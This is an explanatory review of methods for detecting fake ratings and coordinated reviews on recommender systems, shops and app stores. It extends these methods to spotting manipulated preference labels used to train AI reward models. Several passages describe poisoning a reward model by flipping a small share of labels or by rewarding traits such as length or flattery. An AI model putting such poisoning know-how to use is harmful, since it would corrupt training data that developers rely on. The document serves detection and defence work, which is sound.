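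Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, developed statistical detectors that need no labelled examples of attacks. PCA-VarSelect, which came out of this line of work, uses principal component analysis (PCA), a way of finding the main patterns in which many variables rise and fall together. The method treats each user as a variable and each film as an observation, and works in four steps:

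1. Put every user's ratings on a common scale.
2. Calculate how strongly each pair of users' ratings vary together.
3. Extract the two or three strongest patterns and give each user a coefficient for each pattern.
4. Rank users by the distance $\sqrt{c_{u1}^2+c_{u2}^2+c_{u3}^2}$ of their coefficients from zero, and flag those with the smallest distances.

Honest users rate many of the same popular films and often agree about them, so their ratings follow the main patterns in the data. Fake profiles with random fillers overlap much less with honest users and score near zero on those patterns.

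The method doesn't determine how many users to flag. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023) sets the share at 10%. With 943 genuine users and 47 fakes, that means flagging 99 users, at least 52 of them genuine. Recall can therefore reach 100%, but precision can't exceed about 47%.

Yang's first paper combined 20 such features, 12 describing a user's ratings and eight describing which films the user rated. The detector used a regression to predict the second group from the first and flagged profiles that fitted the regression badly. On a bandwagon nuke attack with an attack size of 12.5% and a filler size of 5.2%, recall was 91.2% and the false positive rate was 11.7%. At those rates, for every 1,000 honest users, the detector flags 114 attack profiles and 117 honest users.

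### Testing an item's ratings over time

Some researchers look for the film under attack instead of the fake users. They assume that the fake ratings are extreme and arrive close together, which makes the attack a rating spike. Gao, Yuan and colleagues (2014), in *Detection of Abnormal Item Based on Time Intervals for Recommender Systems*, divided each film's ratings into equal time intervals and compared the mix of one- to five-star ratings in each interval with the mix in all the others. The chi-squared statistic measures the difference:

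$$\chi^2=\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\frac{(A_{ij}-E_{ij})^2}{E_{ij}},\qquad E_{ij}=\frac{R_iC_j}{N}.$$

$A_{ij}$ is the number of $j$-star ratings inside the interval ($i=1$) or outside it ($i=2$), and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the mix of star ratings were the same in both. $R_i$ and $C_j$ are the row and column totals, and $N$ is the total number of ratings.

In their example, a film received 146 ratings over seven months. The second month had 49 of them, including 20 of the film's 32 five-star ratings. The expected number of five-star ratings that month was 32 × 49/146, or 10.7, so this cell adds (20 − 10.7)²/10.7, or about 8.0. The ten cells total 19.5, well above the usual threshold of 9.488.

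The paper treats the month as attacked, but describes the film only as a random choice from MovieLens and mentions no added ratings. If nobody had added any, the team would have counted the same flag as a false positive in its own experiments. The threshold means that about 5% of honest intervals will exceed it by chance, so a film with seven honest months has roughly a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. The paper misreads the threshold to mean that a flagged interval is 95% likely to be an attack.

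Fixed intervals can also split an attack in two or bury it among honest ratings. Gao, Tian and colleagues (2015), in *Item Anomaly Detection Based on Dynamic Partition for Time Series*, therefore set the boundaries by the gaps between ratings, so that ratings in quick succession fall into one interval. They tested four attack types on films with at least 20 ratings. The ranges below cover all four types and filler sizes from 1% to 10%:

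| Attack size | Fake profiles | Push attacks found | Nuke attacks found | Honest intervals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 70–80% | 83–88% | 5.6–6.1% |
| 3% | 28 | 93–95% | 93–98% | 5.7–6.8% |
| 7% | 66 | 96–98% | 95–99% | 5.8–7.6% |
| 15% | 141 | 97–99% | 97–99% | 5.7–9.1% |

Filler size made little difference, because the test uses only the ratings of the film being tested. The false positive rates are per interval, so a rate of 5.6% would produce about 940 false alarms if each of the 1,682 films had ten honest intervals. A stricter setting lowered the rate to 3.7%, but the method then found fewer than 40% of push attacks with an attack size of 1%.

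In *Detection of Shilling Attack Based on T-distribution on the Dynamic Time Intervals*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2019) replaced the chi-squared test with a statistic modelled on the t-test, which compares two averages relative to the spread of the data. They split a film's rating history at the longest gaps between ratings and compared every pair of intervals. They then flagged intervals that differed from unusually many others and contained many ratings close together. With ten fake profiles, recall was 96.5% for push attacks and 90.5% for nuke attacks, and the false positive rate stayed below about 2.8%. The 2015 chi-squared method found 75% of the same push attacks.

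The statistic differs from a true t-test because it divides the sum of the ratings by the number of different star values instead of the number of ratings, so fifty five-star ratings have an "average" of 250. It therefore partly measures volume, which helps detect bursts but could also flag a film that suddenly becomes popular. Liu and colleagues tried to avoid such false alarms. Their detector predicts each film's running total of stars with a Kalman filter, which updates its forecast as data arrive. It raises an alarm only if a four-day block departs from the forecast both in total and per rating. Precision stayed above 80%, though it was lower for small bandwagon attacks than for the other types.

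### Measuring the shift in an item's vector

Shams and Leith's method measures how far new ratings move the recommender's picture of a film. It applies to matrix factorisation, in which the system learns a short list of numbers, or vector, for each user and each film, and multiplies the two to predict a rating. When a block of new ratings $y$ arrives from users whose vectors form the matrix $X$, the film's vector $V$ changes by

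$$\hat V - V = A^{-1}X\,(I+X^{\top}A^{-1}X)^{-1}(y-X^{\top}V).$$

The last bracket is the difference between the new ratings and the ratings the system predicted. The matrix $A$ is built from the vectors of users who had already rated the film, so it grows with the number of those users and reduces the effect of each later rating.

The formula reduces to an ordinary average if each vector has only one number, every user's number is set to 1, and a small correction term is left out. If 20 people have given a film an average of 3 stars, one new five-star rating raises its value to 3.10, and ten raise it to 3.67. Ten honest ratings that average 3 leave the value unchanged.

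The detector measures the distance between the film's vector and the vector of one randomly chosen group of users with similar tastes. If a block of ratings increases this distance by more than a set threshold, the system leaves the block out of training. Shams and Leith acknowledge that the choice of group and threshold strongly affects the results.

They compared the method with PCA-VarSelect and with a detector based on mean prediction error, which looks for large gaps between predicted and actual ratings. The table gives the share of average attacks found on MovieLens 100K, with an attack size of 5% and a filler size of 10%:

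| Detector | Fillers from the most popular 60% of films | Fillers from the most popular 20% | Fillers from the most popular 20%, and four stars for the target instead of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean prediction error | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Item vector shift | 100% | 100% | 86% |

Two small changes to the attack, using popular filler items and giving four-star ratings, defeated PCA-VarSelect and halved the recall of the prediction-error method. Popular fillers make fake profiles overlap with honest ones, which removes the difference that PCA-VarSelect measures. A four-star rating is closer to what the system predicts, so the prediction-error method is less likely to flag it.

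The item-vector method performed better. It found every undisguised attack with a false positive rate below 10%. At that same rate, recall for four-star attacks was about 80% for average attacks and 60% for random ones. Finding nearly all of the four-star attacks required flagging about 35% of honest blocks.

### Small attacks and thin data

Few of these methods find small attacks reliably. Shams and Leith's detector failed when the attack size was below 1%. When the 2015 chi-squared test covered all films, including those with few ratings, it found fewer than 45% of push attacks by five fake profiles and fewer than 55% of nuke attacks. Detectors that score users also need enough ratings per profile, and Yang lists six earlier detectors that performed poorly when the filler size was small.

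Shams and Leith argue that such small attacks barely change a film's standing, and the 2014 chi-squared paper says they can't influence recommendations. That may be true of a film with hundreds of ratings. *Hijacking online reviews* (Fujisaki and Yang, 2026) simulated a site where people prefer to review items that already have high averages. One malicious reviewer gave the highest rating to the worst of 50 items and the lowest to the best. If the items had no earlier reviews, the site's averages became clearly less accurate and the worst item climbed many places, because later reviewers reacted to the false scores. With two honest reviews per item, the loss of accuracy was much smaller, and with five or more it was close to negligible.

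That simulation measured damage without testing a detector, and it involved no coordination because only one reviewer was malicious. But it suggests that small attacks do the most harm to items with few ratings, which the detectors also handle worst. In MovieLens 100K, 44% of films have fewer than 20 ratings. Yuan and colleagues left out films with fewer than ten, and Shams and Leith tested only films with at least 20 to 25 genuine ratings from each group of users. Such exclusions are even harder to justify for preference labels, because flipping 0.3% of them was enough to push one answer to the top of a reward model's ranking.

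### When researchers write the attacks

Researchers who plant fake profiles can choose both the attack and the detector's settings. Yuan and colleagues placed their fake ratings no more than 1,000 seconds apart. They then used planted attacks to tune the rule that splits a film's rating history into intervals, and settled on a tolerance of 1,400 seconds (0.389 hours). The rule therefore kept the fakes together in one interval, as intended. Their 96.5% recall is weak evidence that the method would catch a group that posts one rating a day.

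Yang's regression had a similar advantage because its training data included examples of all eight attack types it was tested on. Liu and colleagues discarded every rating below five stars after finding a suspicious period, so their filter could not have caught a push attack that used four-star ratings. In each case the researchers stated the assumption, and it may describe many real attackers, who have reason to save time and use extreme ratings, but the experiments can't show how many.

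Detectors' results on unfamiliar attacks vary widely. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check whether the titles and descriptions of the items in a suspicious profile made sense together, and reports that this also worked on attack methods absent from the model's training. But *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that a detector with a recall of about 90% on three earlier attacks found only 34.5% of the fake profiles in a new one. That paper aimed to present a strong attack, so its choice of test could be as biased as that of a team promoting a detector.

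Profiles copied from real users are the hardest case for any method that scores users. *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026) describes attacks that reuse real users' ratings as a known limit. Such a profile matches an honest person's except for its rating of the target, so RDMA, the Hv-score and PCA-VarSelect have almost nothing abnormal to measure. The remaining evidence is how many ratings the target received, when they arrived and how far they moved its score.

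## Fake ratings found on real review and app platforms

Online shops, review sites and app stores contain fake ratings that sellers paid for, so researchers can use their data to test detectors against real manipulation tactics. They usually run a detector over a whole site, inspect the accounts or products it ranks as most suspicious, and count how many appear fraudulent. This measures precision among the top-ranked results, but researchers can't measure recall because nobody has a list of all the fakes.

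### Days above the fence

The simplest way to find a rating spike is to compare each day with a business's usual days. Trinh, More and colleagues (2016), in *Quarantine Deceiving Yelp's Users by Detecting Unreliable Rating Reviews*, did this for Yelp, a site where people review local businesses. Their rule sorts the daily numbers of positive reviews from smallest to largest. The first quartile, $Q_1$, is the value a quarter of the way up the list, and the third quartile, $Q_3$, is three-quarters of the way up. The gap between them, the interquartile range, measures how much ordinary days vary. A day counts as a spike if it exceeds the outlier fence:

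$$\text{fence} = Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1).$$

Here is the rule applied to two invented weeks at a restaurant that normally gets one to four positive reviews a day:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | $Q_1$ | $Q_3$ | Fence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-day campaign | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Two-day campaign | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 14 | 2 | 14 | 32 |

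The one-day campaign stands out, since 15 is more than twice the fence. The two-day campaign has about twice as many fakes but goes undetected, because its busy days raise the third quartile, which raises the fence. A longer record would solve this because the fence stays low until busy days make up about a quarter of the record.

When records are long, the rule flags too many businesses. If daily counts followed a bell curve, about 0.35% of days with only honest reviews would exceed the fence, so most businesses with years of honest reviews would have at least one such day. Trinh and colleagues applied the rule to reviews from 2004 to 2016 and flagged 2,715 of 3,202 businesses (85%). They describe these businesses as subject to spamming, but ordinary variation in honest reviews could also have triggered the flags.

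The same paper calls more than 80% of 46 very popular reviewers untrustworthy, for a similarly weak reason. It counted a rating as deceptive if it was more than half a star from the business's average. Yelp ratings come in whole stars, so if a business averages 4.2, only a four-star rating passes. Under the strictest limit tested, 38 of the reviewers had more than the ten deceptive ratings allowed. But the 46 reviewers had written about 2,000 reviews each, so even honest ones would probably exceed that limit.

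Trinh and colleagues also repeat a useful result from earlier work: raising a business's average by half a star takes at least $n/7$ fake reviews, where $n$ is the number of genuine ones. If the genuine average is $R$ and every fake gives five stars, the number needed is

$$k = \frac{0.5\,n}{4.5 - R}.$$

This equals $n/7$ only if every genuine review gives one star. A business with 70 genuine reviews needs 35 fakes if those reviews average 3.5, and 70 if they average 4.0. A campaign to raise the rating of a business that already has many good reviews therefore has to be large.

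### Several signals at once

A spike in reviews alone doesn't show whether a product has bought reviews or become popular, so *Temporal Opinion Spam Detection by Multivariate Indicative Signals* (Ye, Kumar and Akoglu, 2016) tracks nine measures of each product over time. Four are the average rating and the numbers of total, positive and negative reviews. Three concern the reviewers: how many are posting for the first time, how many never post again, and how new their accounts are. The last two measure how evenly the star ratings are spread and how regular the gaps between reviews are.

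The spread of star ratings is a low-variance signal, meaning one that reveals ratings that vary less than honest ones. Ye and colleagues measure it by entropy,

$$E = -\sum_{r=1}^{5} p_r \log_2 p_r,$$

where $p_r$ is the share of ratings with $r$ stars. Suppose 40% of a product's honest ratings are fives, 30% are fours and 10% are each of the rest. The entropy is 2.05. If a campaign doubles the number of ratings with nothing but fives, it drops to 1.42.

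The method continuously monitors one measure, called the lead signal. When the lead signal is the number of positive reviews, a simple model forecasts each period's count from the previous few, and an alarm is raised if the actual count exceeds the forecast by a large enough margin. The method then checks the other measures just before and during the alarm, counting only changes in the suspicious direction. It ranks products by how many measures were abnormal and by how much.

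Ye and colleagues tried this on 1.1 million reviews from an unnamed app store and 3.3 million from the Indian online shop Flipkart. One game's average rating had fallen from four stars to below three, and many reviewers complained that it crashed. Bursts of four- and five-star reviews then arrived seven weeks apart, in weeks 168, 175, 182 and 189. Most came from accounts that never reviewed anything else, and many shared the same phrases. The method found all four bursts when it used the number of positive reviews as the lead signal, but only the first two when it used the average rating.

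A hair product on Flipkart received about 80 reviews in one week, mostly with three or four stars. These raised its average and looked less suspicious than a run of five-star ratings. A filter that kept only five-star ratings, like one of the simulated detectors in the previous section, would have missed most of this campaign. The accounts were young but not brand new, so the two measures of first-time and one-time reviewers didn't change. The same people had given similar ratings to other hair products in the same periods. Ye and colleagues suspect that one seller was behind all of them.

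The strongest case involved two books by one author. One received 125 five-star reviews, almost all within two days, and nearly all of the accounts that posted them also reviewed the other book, in almost the same order. Both books averaged about 4.4 on Flipkart but 3.2 or 3.3 on the book review site Goodreads. Honest reviews could produce the difference in averages but would be very unlikely to produce the matching order.

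The method also flagged a whip-sound app that had appeared in an episode of the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory* on 8 March 2012. Viewers began downloading and reviewing the app the next day. Positive reviews jumped and the average rating rose, as in a paid campaign. Negative reviews also rose, though by less, which is a clue that a human investigator could use. Ye and colleagues present the case as evidence that the method can spot new trends, but a platform that automatically deleted the flagged reviews would have deleted honest ones.

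Neither dataset identifies the real campaigns, so these cases from the top of the ranking don't establish the method's recall or false positive rate.

### Reviewers who disagree and reviewers who never vary

A fake rating often has to contradict honest ones to have any effect. Savage, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Detection of opinion spam based on anomalous rating deviation*, count how often each reviewer disagrees with the majority. A rating disagrees if it is below three stars when the product's average is three or more, or the reverse. Let $\phi$ be the share of all ratings on the site that disagree. If $k$ of a reviewer's $n$ ratings disagree, the probability that an ordinary reviewer would disagree at least that often is

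$$\psi = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{i}\phi^i(1-\phi)^{n-i}.$$

Savage and colleagues tested 1.86 million Amazon reviewers for disagreeing with the majority more often than chance would explain. Suppose 10% of all ratings disagree with the majority. An honest reviewer who rates 20 products then has a probability of about 0.0004 of disagreeing on at least 8. In a group of 1.86 million honest reviewers who each rated 20 products, about 800 would do this by chance. The researchers therefore set a much stricter limit of about 0.00000003, which in this example means disagreeing on at least 13 of the 20 products. The test couldn't flag anybody with fewer than eight ratings, even if all of them disagreed with the majority, so it misses accounts that post a few fakes and disappear.

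Fake ratings can also shift the average, as in the simulated attacks. To correct for this, the method gives less weight to reviewers who disagree often, recalculates the averages and repeats this up to ten times. This works if honest reviewers outnumber the fake accounts on most of the products those accounts rate. If the fake accounts are in the majority on all their targets, they keep their full weight and the honest reviewers lose some of theirs.

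On Amazon, the test flagged 187 suspects. Savage and colleagues examined the 20 who disagreed most often and judged 17 of them very likely to be spammers, because they repeated text, posted many reviews on one day or attacked a narrow group of products. Some of these reviewers may have been sincere. One had panned several albums by each of three female pop singers, and another's ratings of books followed a strong political bias. The paper's term for this is "agenda spam". It may be unhelpful to shoppers, but a person can do it sincerely and without coordinating with anyone.

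A five-star rating never disagrees with the majority if the product already averages three stars or more, so the test misses fake five-star ratings on these products, however many a seller buys.

EdgeCentric, a method from Shah, Beutel and colleagues (2015), in *EdgeCentric*, looks for unusual patterns of ratings whether or not they contradict anybody. It compares the share of each star rating that a user gives, $p_i$, with the typical share, $c_i$. In its simplest form, a user with $n$ ratings gets the score

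$$\delta = n\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{c_i}.$$

The score is the number of extra bits needed to store a user's ratings in a code designed for typical ones. If 40% of all ratings are fives, a user who gives only fives scores about 1.3 bits per rating. Such a user scores about 4 bits after three ratings, which is unremarkable, and about 264 after 200. The full version compares each user with several common patterns instead of one, and can score the gaps between ratings in the same way.

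In the same app-store data that Ye and colleagues used, the most abnormal user had given 186 five-star ratings to one app and a single one-star rating to another. In the accompanying reviews, the user promised readers free money. Other users ranked as highly abnormal posted personal codes that seem to have earned them rewards when other people used them. This is real spam, but each account may have belonged to one person working alone.

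Flipkart's experts then checked the 250 users EdgeCentric ranked as most abnormal. They judged 87% of the top 100 to be fraudulent, and more than 70% of all 250. The top-ranked user had given 3,692 five-star ratings, on average a few seconds apart. The check was not fully independent, because the experts based their judgements partly on the pattern and frequency of ratings, which EdgeCentric also measures.

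Shah and colleagues say they could not calculate recall. The experts found at least 175 fraudulent users among the 250. If Flipkart had 250 fraudulent users in total, recall would be 70%. If it had 25,000 among its 1.1 million reviewers, recall would be 0.7%. Precision would be the same in both cases.

That precision also depended on the site. The score found fraud on Flipkart, but among people who reviewed health products on Amazon, the five users it rated most abnormal all had badges marking them as high-status reviewers. One had given four or five stars to 317 of 348 health products. Many sellers send such reviewers free samples, which may make their ratings generous, but they reviewed openly and at length.

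### Accounts that act together

Running fake accounts takes money and effort. Dery, Hermel and Jelnov note in *Cheating in Ranking Systems* (2019) that rating an app on Google Play requires a Google account, a registered phone and an installed copy of the app. Manipulators therefore reuse their accounts, and may rate as many as 500 apps a day. Researchers call it lockstep behaviour when many accounts rate the same targets at about the same time.

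Hired accounts that all rate the same items stand out in a grid with a row for each user, a column for each item, and a mark wherever a user has rated an item. On a site with 100,000 users and 10,000 items, where the average user rates ten items, one cell in 1,000 has a mark. Twenty users and ten items chosen at random have 200 cells between them, which contain 0.2 marks on average. Twenty hired accounts that all rate the same ten items fill all 200, forming what researchers call a dense block. Each account can still look normal on its own, since ten ratings is the average.

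Shared taste also creates blocks. Fans of a film series may all rate the same ten films, but they are unlikely to do so on the same afternoon. *CopyCatch* (2013), a method for finding bought Likes on Facebook, therefore looks at both which Pages users Liked and when. It uses no other data, such as what the accounts post. The patent document *Detection of lockstep behavior* defines the suspicious pattern as groups of users who Like similar groups of Pages within a given time window.

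Hired accounts gain little by also rating popular items to look normal, because those ratings fall outside the block and leave it just as full. To thin out the block, an organiser has to give each account different targets or spread the work over months. Even a detector that organisers know how to avoid can therefore force them to use more accounts or take more time.

Singh, Desur and colleagues (2022), in *Erasing Labor with Labor*, looked for lockstep behaviour on Google Play. They collected about 319,000 reviews of 60 apps that reward people for installing other apps. Some reviewers admitted being paid, including one who wrote of giving five stars "to get credits". The team separated reviews at or above an app's overall rating, which could boost it, from those below, then used an algorithm to search each group for sudden increases from one period to the next.

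In the 50 most suspicious clusters of boosting reviews, 47 contained at least one pair of nearly identical reviews, compared with 21 of the 50 most suspicious clusters of low ratings. Singh and colleagues take this as promising evidence of fraud, but most of the matching reviews were short phrases like "good app" and "very good app", which honest people write too. The boosting clusters were also much larger. They averaged 94 reviews (about 4,400 possible pairs), while the clusters of low ratings averaged nine (36 possible pairs), so a match was far more likely to occur by chance in a boosting cluster.

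The study is also weaker evidence about shared targets than its description suggests. The 319,000 reviews came from 301,000 people, so most of them reviewed only one of the 60 apps. The search mainly found bursts of reviews on single apps, though in one example three people boosted the same two apps on the same day.

### Sellers caught buying reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) observed Amazon sellers buying fake reviews, so it did not have to guess who cheated. Research assistants joined private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers, who buy the product, post a five-star review and get a refund from the seller. The assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were doing this. On any given day, the team found about 23 such groups, averaging 16,000 members each.

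Bought reviews were hard to spot with the methods above. The products already averaged 4.4 stars, so more five-star reviews would agree with the majority. Their weekly number of reviews nearly doubled, but twice the ordinary two or three a day would still be below the restaurant's fence of seven. The reviewers were real people who had bought the product.

A second study by He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2022), tested which features separated these products from 2,714 competitors that appeared in the same searches. They linked two products whenever the same person had reviewed both. Two features of this network, the clustering coefficient and eigenvector centrality, mattered most. The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs among a product's neighbours that are also linked to each other. For example, a product linked to four others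 has six pairs of neighbours, and if five of those pairs are linked, its coefficient is 5/6. Eigenvector centrality is high for products linked to others that themselves have many links.

Both features are high for sellers who buy reviews because they recruit from the same limited pool of reviewers, whereas ordinary products draw reviews from millions of customers. A seller can ask for more natural wording or better photographs, but it is much harder to find reviewers no other seller has used.

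He and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest. In the table below, AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random buyer a higher score than a random competitor, and guessing would give 0.5. The last column applies the measured error rates to a shop where 5% of products buy reviews, compared with more than a third in the study.

| Features | AUC | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 5% buy |
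|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 0.89 | 80% | 16% | 21% |
| Ratings, timing and other review data | 0.87 | 75% | 14% | 22% |
| Words in reviews | 0.86 | 56% | 7% | 29% |
| Images | 0.59 | 34% | 21% | 8% |
| All together | 0.93 | 83% | 12% | 27% |

Shared reviewers had a slightly higher AUC than any other single type of evidence, in a test of only about 840 products. Recall measures how many buyers of fake reviews are caught, so the high recall of shared reviewers doesn't support the paper's claim that they suit a platform that wants to avoid false positives. The classifier that used only words wrongly flagged less than half as many competitors as the one that used shared reviewers. A platform could reduce false positives by flagging only the highest scores, but it would miss more buyers. At the published settings, even with all the evidence combined, about three-quarters of the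 products flagged would be innocent in a shop where 5% of products had bought fake reviews.

The true figure could be better, because the competitors were only products that the assistants had not seen recruiting. Some may have bought reviews elsewhere, and a correct flag on one of those counts as an error. Amazon's deletions can't show which competitors did so. The market study found that Amazon eventually removed 43% of reviews from the products seen recruiting, but also 23% from the competitors. Studies that treat removed reviews as the fakes, as many earlier ones did, probably mislabel many genuine reviews as fake and many fake ones as genuine.

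He and colleagues also tried to find buyers without using any known examples, among about 65,000 home and kitchen products. An algorithm sorted the products into 20 groups by similarity, and two of the groups, with 3.4% of the products, contained about 70% of the suspected buyers. But the team's own classifier had flagged those suspected buyers, and it relies heavily on the same network features that distinguished the two groups. The result shows that the two approaches agree, but showing that they are right would require new observations of actual sales.

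*Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026) reports recall measured on real manipulators, which is rare in this field. Using only public data, its method found 92.2% of the Amazon reviewers whom the researchers had independently observed being recruited in Facebook groups. Of the 100 bursts of reviews it ranked most suspicious, 87 were on products the researchers had seen in those groups. The other 13 could be false alarms or campaigns organised elsewhere.

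The 92.2% recall applies to reviewers recruited where researchers could watch. Sellers who recruit through private contacts or other websites may use different reviewers who overlap less, and the method's recall for them is unknown. Overgoor and colleagues estimate that nearly one in five of the five-star reviews in a large 2023 Amazon dataset belong to patterns that strongly suggest coordinated recruitment. The share of reviews that sellers paid for could be lower, because these patterns can include honest customers who bought the same products, or higher, if many paid reviewers left no such pattern.

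## Which rating signals still work on preference labels

A seller who buys fake reviews can send the reviewers to a particular product, but someone who bribes a paid annotator usually can't choose which comparisons that annotator will see. Differences like this determine which of the signals used on shopping and film sites also work on preference labels. Few studies have tested this directly, so much of the answer is inferred from how companies organise labelling and checked, where possible, against studies of honest annotators and other paid work.

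| | Recommender ratings | Preference labels from paid annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the item | The user | A task queue |
| Ratings per item | Hundreds for popular items | Often one, sometimes three to five |
| Scale | One to five stars | Usually a choice between two answers |
| Identity | Open sign-up | Contract or vetted account |
| Timing | Continuous | In batches |
| Manipulator's target | A named item | Often a property of answers |

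A film site's users choose what to rate, and their choices can be evidence of manipulation. A queue that assigns comparisons to annotators removes that evidence, but it also protects against narrow attacks. Suppose a dataset has 100 labels on the Ramaphosa pair from the first section, and 20 of its 1,000 annotators are manipulators. If the queue is random, the manipulators supply two of the 100 labels on average, but they would need 24 to reverse the majority. On a film site, all 20 could rate their target. The protection is weaker where annotators chat with a model before judging it, because they choose the subject.

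In paid labelling, the manipulator has to work with whatever answers appear. Wu and colleagues assume this in their attacks, because developers usually fix the answers beforehand. Properties such as length, formatting or flattery are therefore a more practical target, since almost every comparison offers a chance to reward them.

Many comparisons get only one label. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) had to discard most of one dataset because its method needs at least two labels per comparison. The labels also contain little information. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), few human preference datasets even let annotators say they are indifferent. A vote for one of two answers can't look extreme the way a five-star rating can.

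Identity checks give an employer of labellers an advantage over the film site. KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen (2014), in *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing*, argue that paid platforms check their users more strictly, which makes automated fake profiles much less likely, though they don't measure this. Thumbs-up buttons and public comparison sites are more like the film site in that they have open sign-up and continuous voting.

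### Spikes become shifts

An employer who releases 5,000 comparisons on a Monday will get a burst of labels that day. The outlier fence would flag the burst even though it has an ordinary cause. A change in which answers win, after adjusting for what was in the batch, is a more useful signal.

Suppose longer answers win 58% of Monday's 2,000 comparisons and 68% of Thursday's 2,000. Chance would almost never produce so large a gap, but a new model that writes much longer answers could. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual evaluation, people slightly preferred longer answers, and this preference grew with the difference in length until the difference passed about 100 words.

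Comparing annotators within one batch helps separate differences between annotators from differences in the answers they were shown. Suppose 400 labels in Thursday's batch came from one staffing agency, whose annotators picked the longer answer 80% of the time, while everyone else picked it 65% of the time. If the queue was random, both groups saw a similar mix of answers, so the 15-point gap probably comes from the annotators. The employer has to define the groups beforehand, for example by agency or start date, because sorting annotators by how often they chose longer answers and then testing the top group would produce a gap even if everyone were honest.

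If an agency's annotators label differently from other groups, the agency may have given them different instructions or longer shifts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can systematically change what annotators reward, though it presents this as a hypothesis to test. Manipulators spread evenly across the groups would produce no gap. The statistics are standard, but it is unknown how many real manipulators they would catch.

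### Low variance and the 40-comparison test

An annotator who always picks the answer on the left is the nearest equivalent, in a two-way choice, to an account that gives only fives. Researchers often randomise the order of the answers in each pair, as *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) did with 100 annotators. An honest annotator then picks the left answer about half the time, and has roughly a one in a trillion chance of picking it 40 times out of 40.

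Always choosing the left answer doesn't favour any kind of answer when the order is random, so it points to carelessness or a crude bot. There is some evidence that real spammers behave this way: Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, found that the minority they could tell apart from honest annotators tended to give fixed answers. Somebody who always picks the longer answer leaves a different pattern over 40 comparisons:

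| Annotator | Left answer chosen | Longer answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | About 20 | About 24 |
| Always picks the left answer | 40 | About 20 |
| Always picks the longer answer | About 20 | 40 |

By position, the third annotator looks as balanced as the first. Counting longer answers exposes the slant. If honest annotators pick the longer answer 60% of the time, the probability of 40 out of 40 is

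$$0.6^{40} \approx 1.3\times 10^{-9},$$

or about one in a billion.

The 60% is realistic for some datasets. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had a language model mark the more verbose answer in each pair and compared its marks with people's choices. Their figures imply that people chose the more verbose answer at least 65% of the time in MultiPref, a public preference dataset, and at least 58% of the time in a sample of Chatbot Arena votes. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people chose the better answer 67% of the time. The better answer was nearly always the longer one, so a concern for quality could explain the whole preference for longer answers. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, which suggests a much weaker preference for length. An employer therefore has to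 measure the honest rate for each dataset. If the rate is 67% rather than 60%, the probability of 40 out of 40 rises to about one in ten million.

The calculation also assumes that all honest annotators have the same taste, which is less safe. Suppose one in 100 likes detail enough to pick the longer answer 95% of the time. Each would have a 13% chance of a perfect 40, so among 1,000 honest annotators, one or two would probably get there. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) predicted people's choices better when they learned separate preferences for each annotator, which is evidence that tastes differ. Other honest people may use length as a shortcut, as *compar:IA* (2026) notes of visitors to the French government's chatbot comparison site. A perfect 40 therefore shows that an annotator is probably following a rule, but it doesn't show the reason.

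The tester also had to think to check length. A manipulator could instead reward flattery, bullet points or mentions of a brand, and Findeis and colleagues call the number of possible traits infinite. Testing 1,000 annotators for 50 traits takes 50,000 tests. If every annotator were honest, about 2,500 of those tests would still raise a false alarm at the usual 5% threshold.

The Bonferroni correction, which Findeis and colleagues use, divides the threshold by the number of tests, making it one in a million here. If honest raters pick the longer answer 60% of the time, the test would flag anyone who picked it at least 38 times out of 40, but it would miss someone who picked it 37 times. With 400 comparisons instead of 40, it would flag anyone who picked the longer answer about 72% of the time or more.

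Movva and colleagues reduce the guesswork by training a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that finds a limited set of features distinguishing the two answers in each pair. They then use a language model to describe each feature. They found 32 features per dataset worked well. In Arena votes, for example, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19.

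An employer could test annotators on these 32 features instead of an open-ended list. But the method uses numerical summaries of the text, which the team thinks are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. It could easily miss a campaign to promote one false claim, especially if the claim appeared in only a few comparisons.

### Lockstep without shared targets

When a queue assigns the work, annotators in the same batch rate the same items at about the same time, so a lockstep detector would flag honest people. Annotators still control their answers, their pace and, often, their devices.

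Copied answers can be a strong signal. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues studied product ratings by 123 paid raters. About 30% of the raters admitted working in groups where one person did the rating and the others copied it with small changes. The study's detector compared how each pair of raters departed from the average ratings, and it had 94.7% recall and 85.7% precision. However, these raters copied to avoid work and did not want to change the results.

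They also used a ten-point scale, which makes accidental matches rarer than a choice between two answers does. Suppose honest annotators agree on 63% of comparisons, as Anthropic's researchers and annotators did. Two annotators who share 20 comparisons would have about a one in 10,000 chance of agreeing on all of them. Since 1,000 annotators form nearly 500,000 pairs, about 50 honest pairs would match perfectly. With 40 shared comparisons, there would almost certainly be none.

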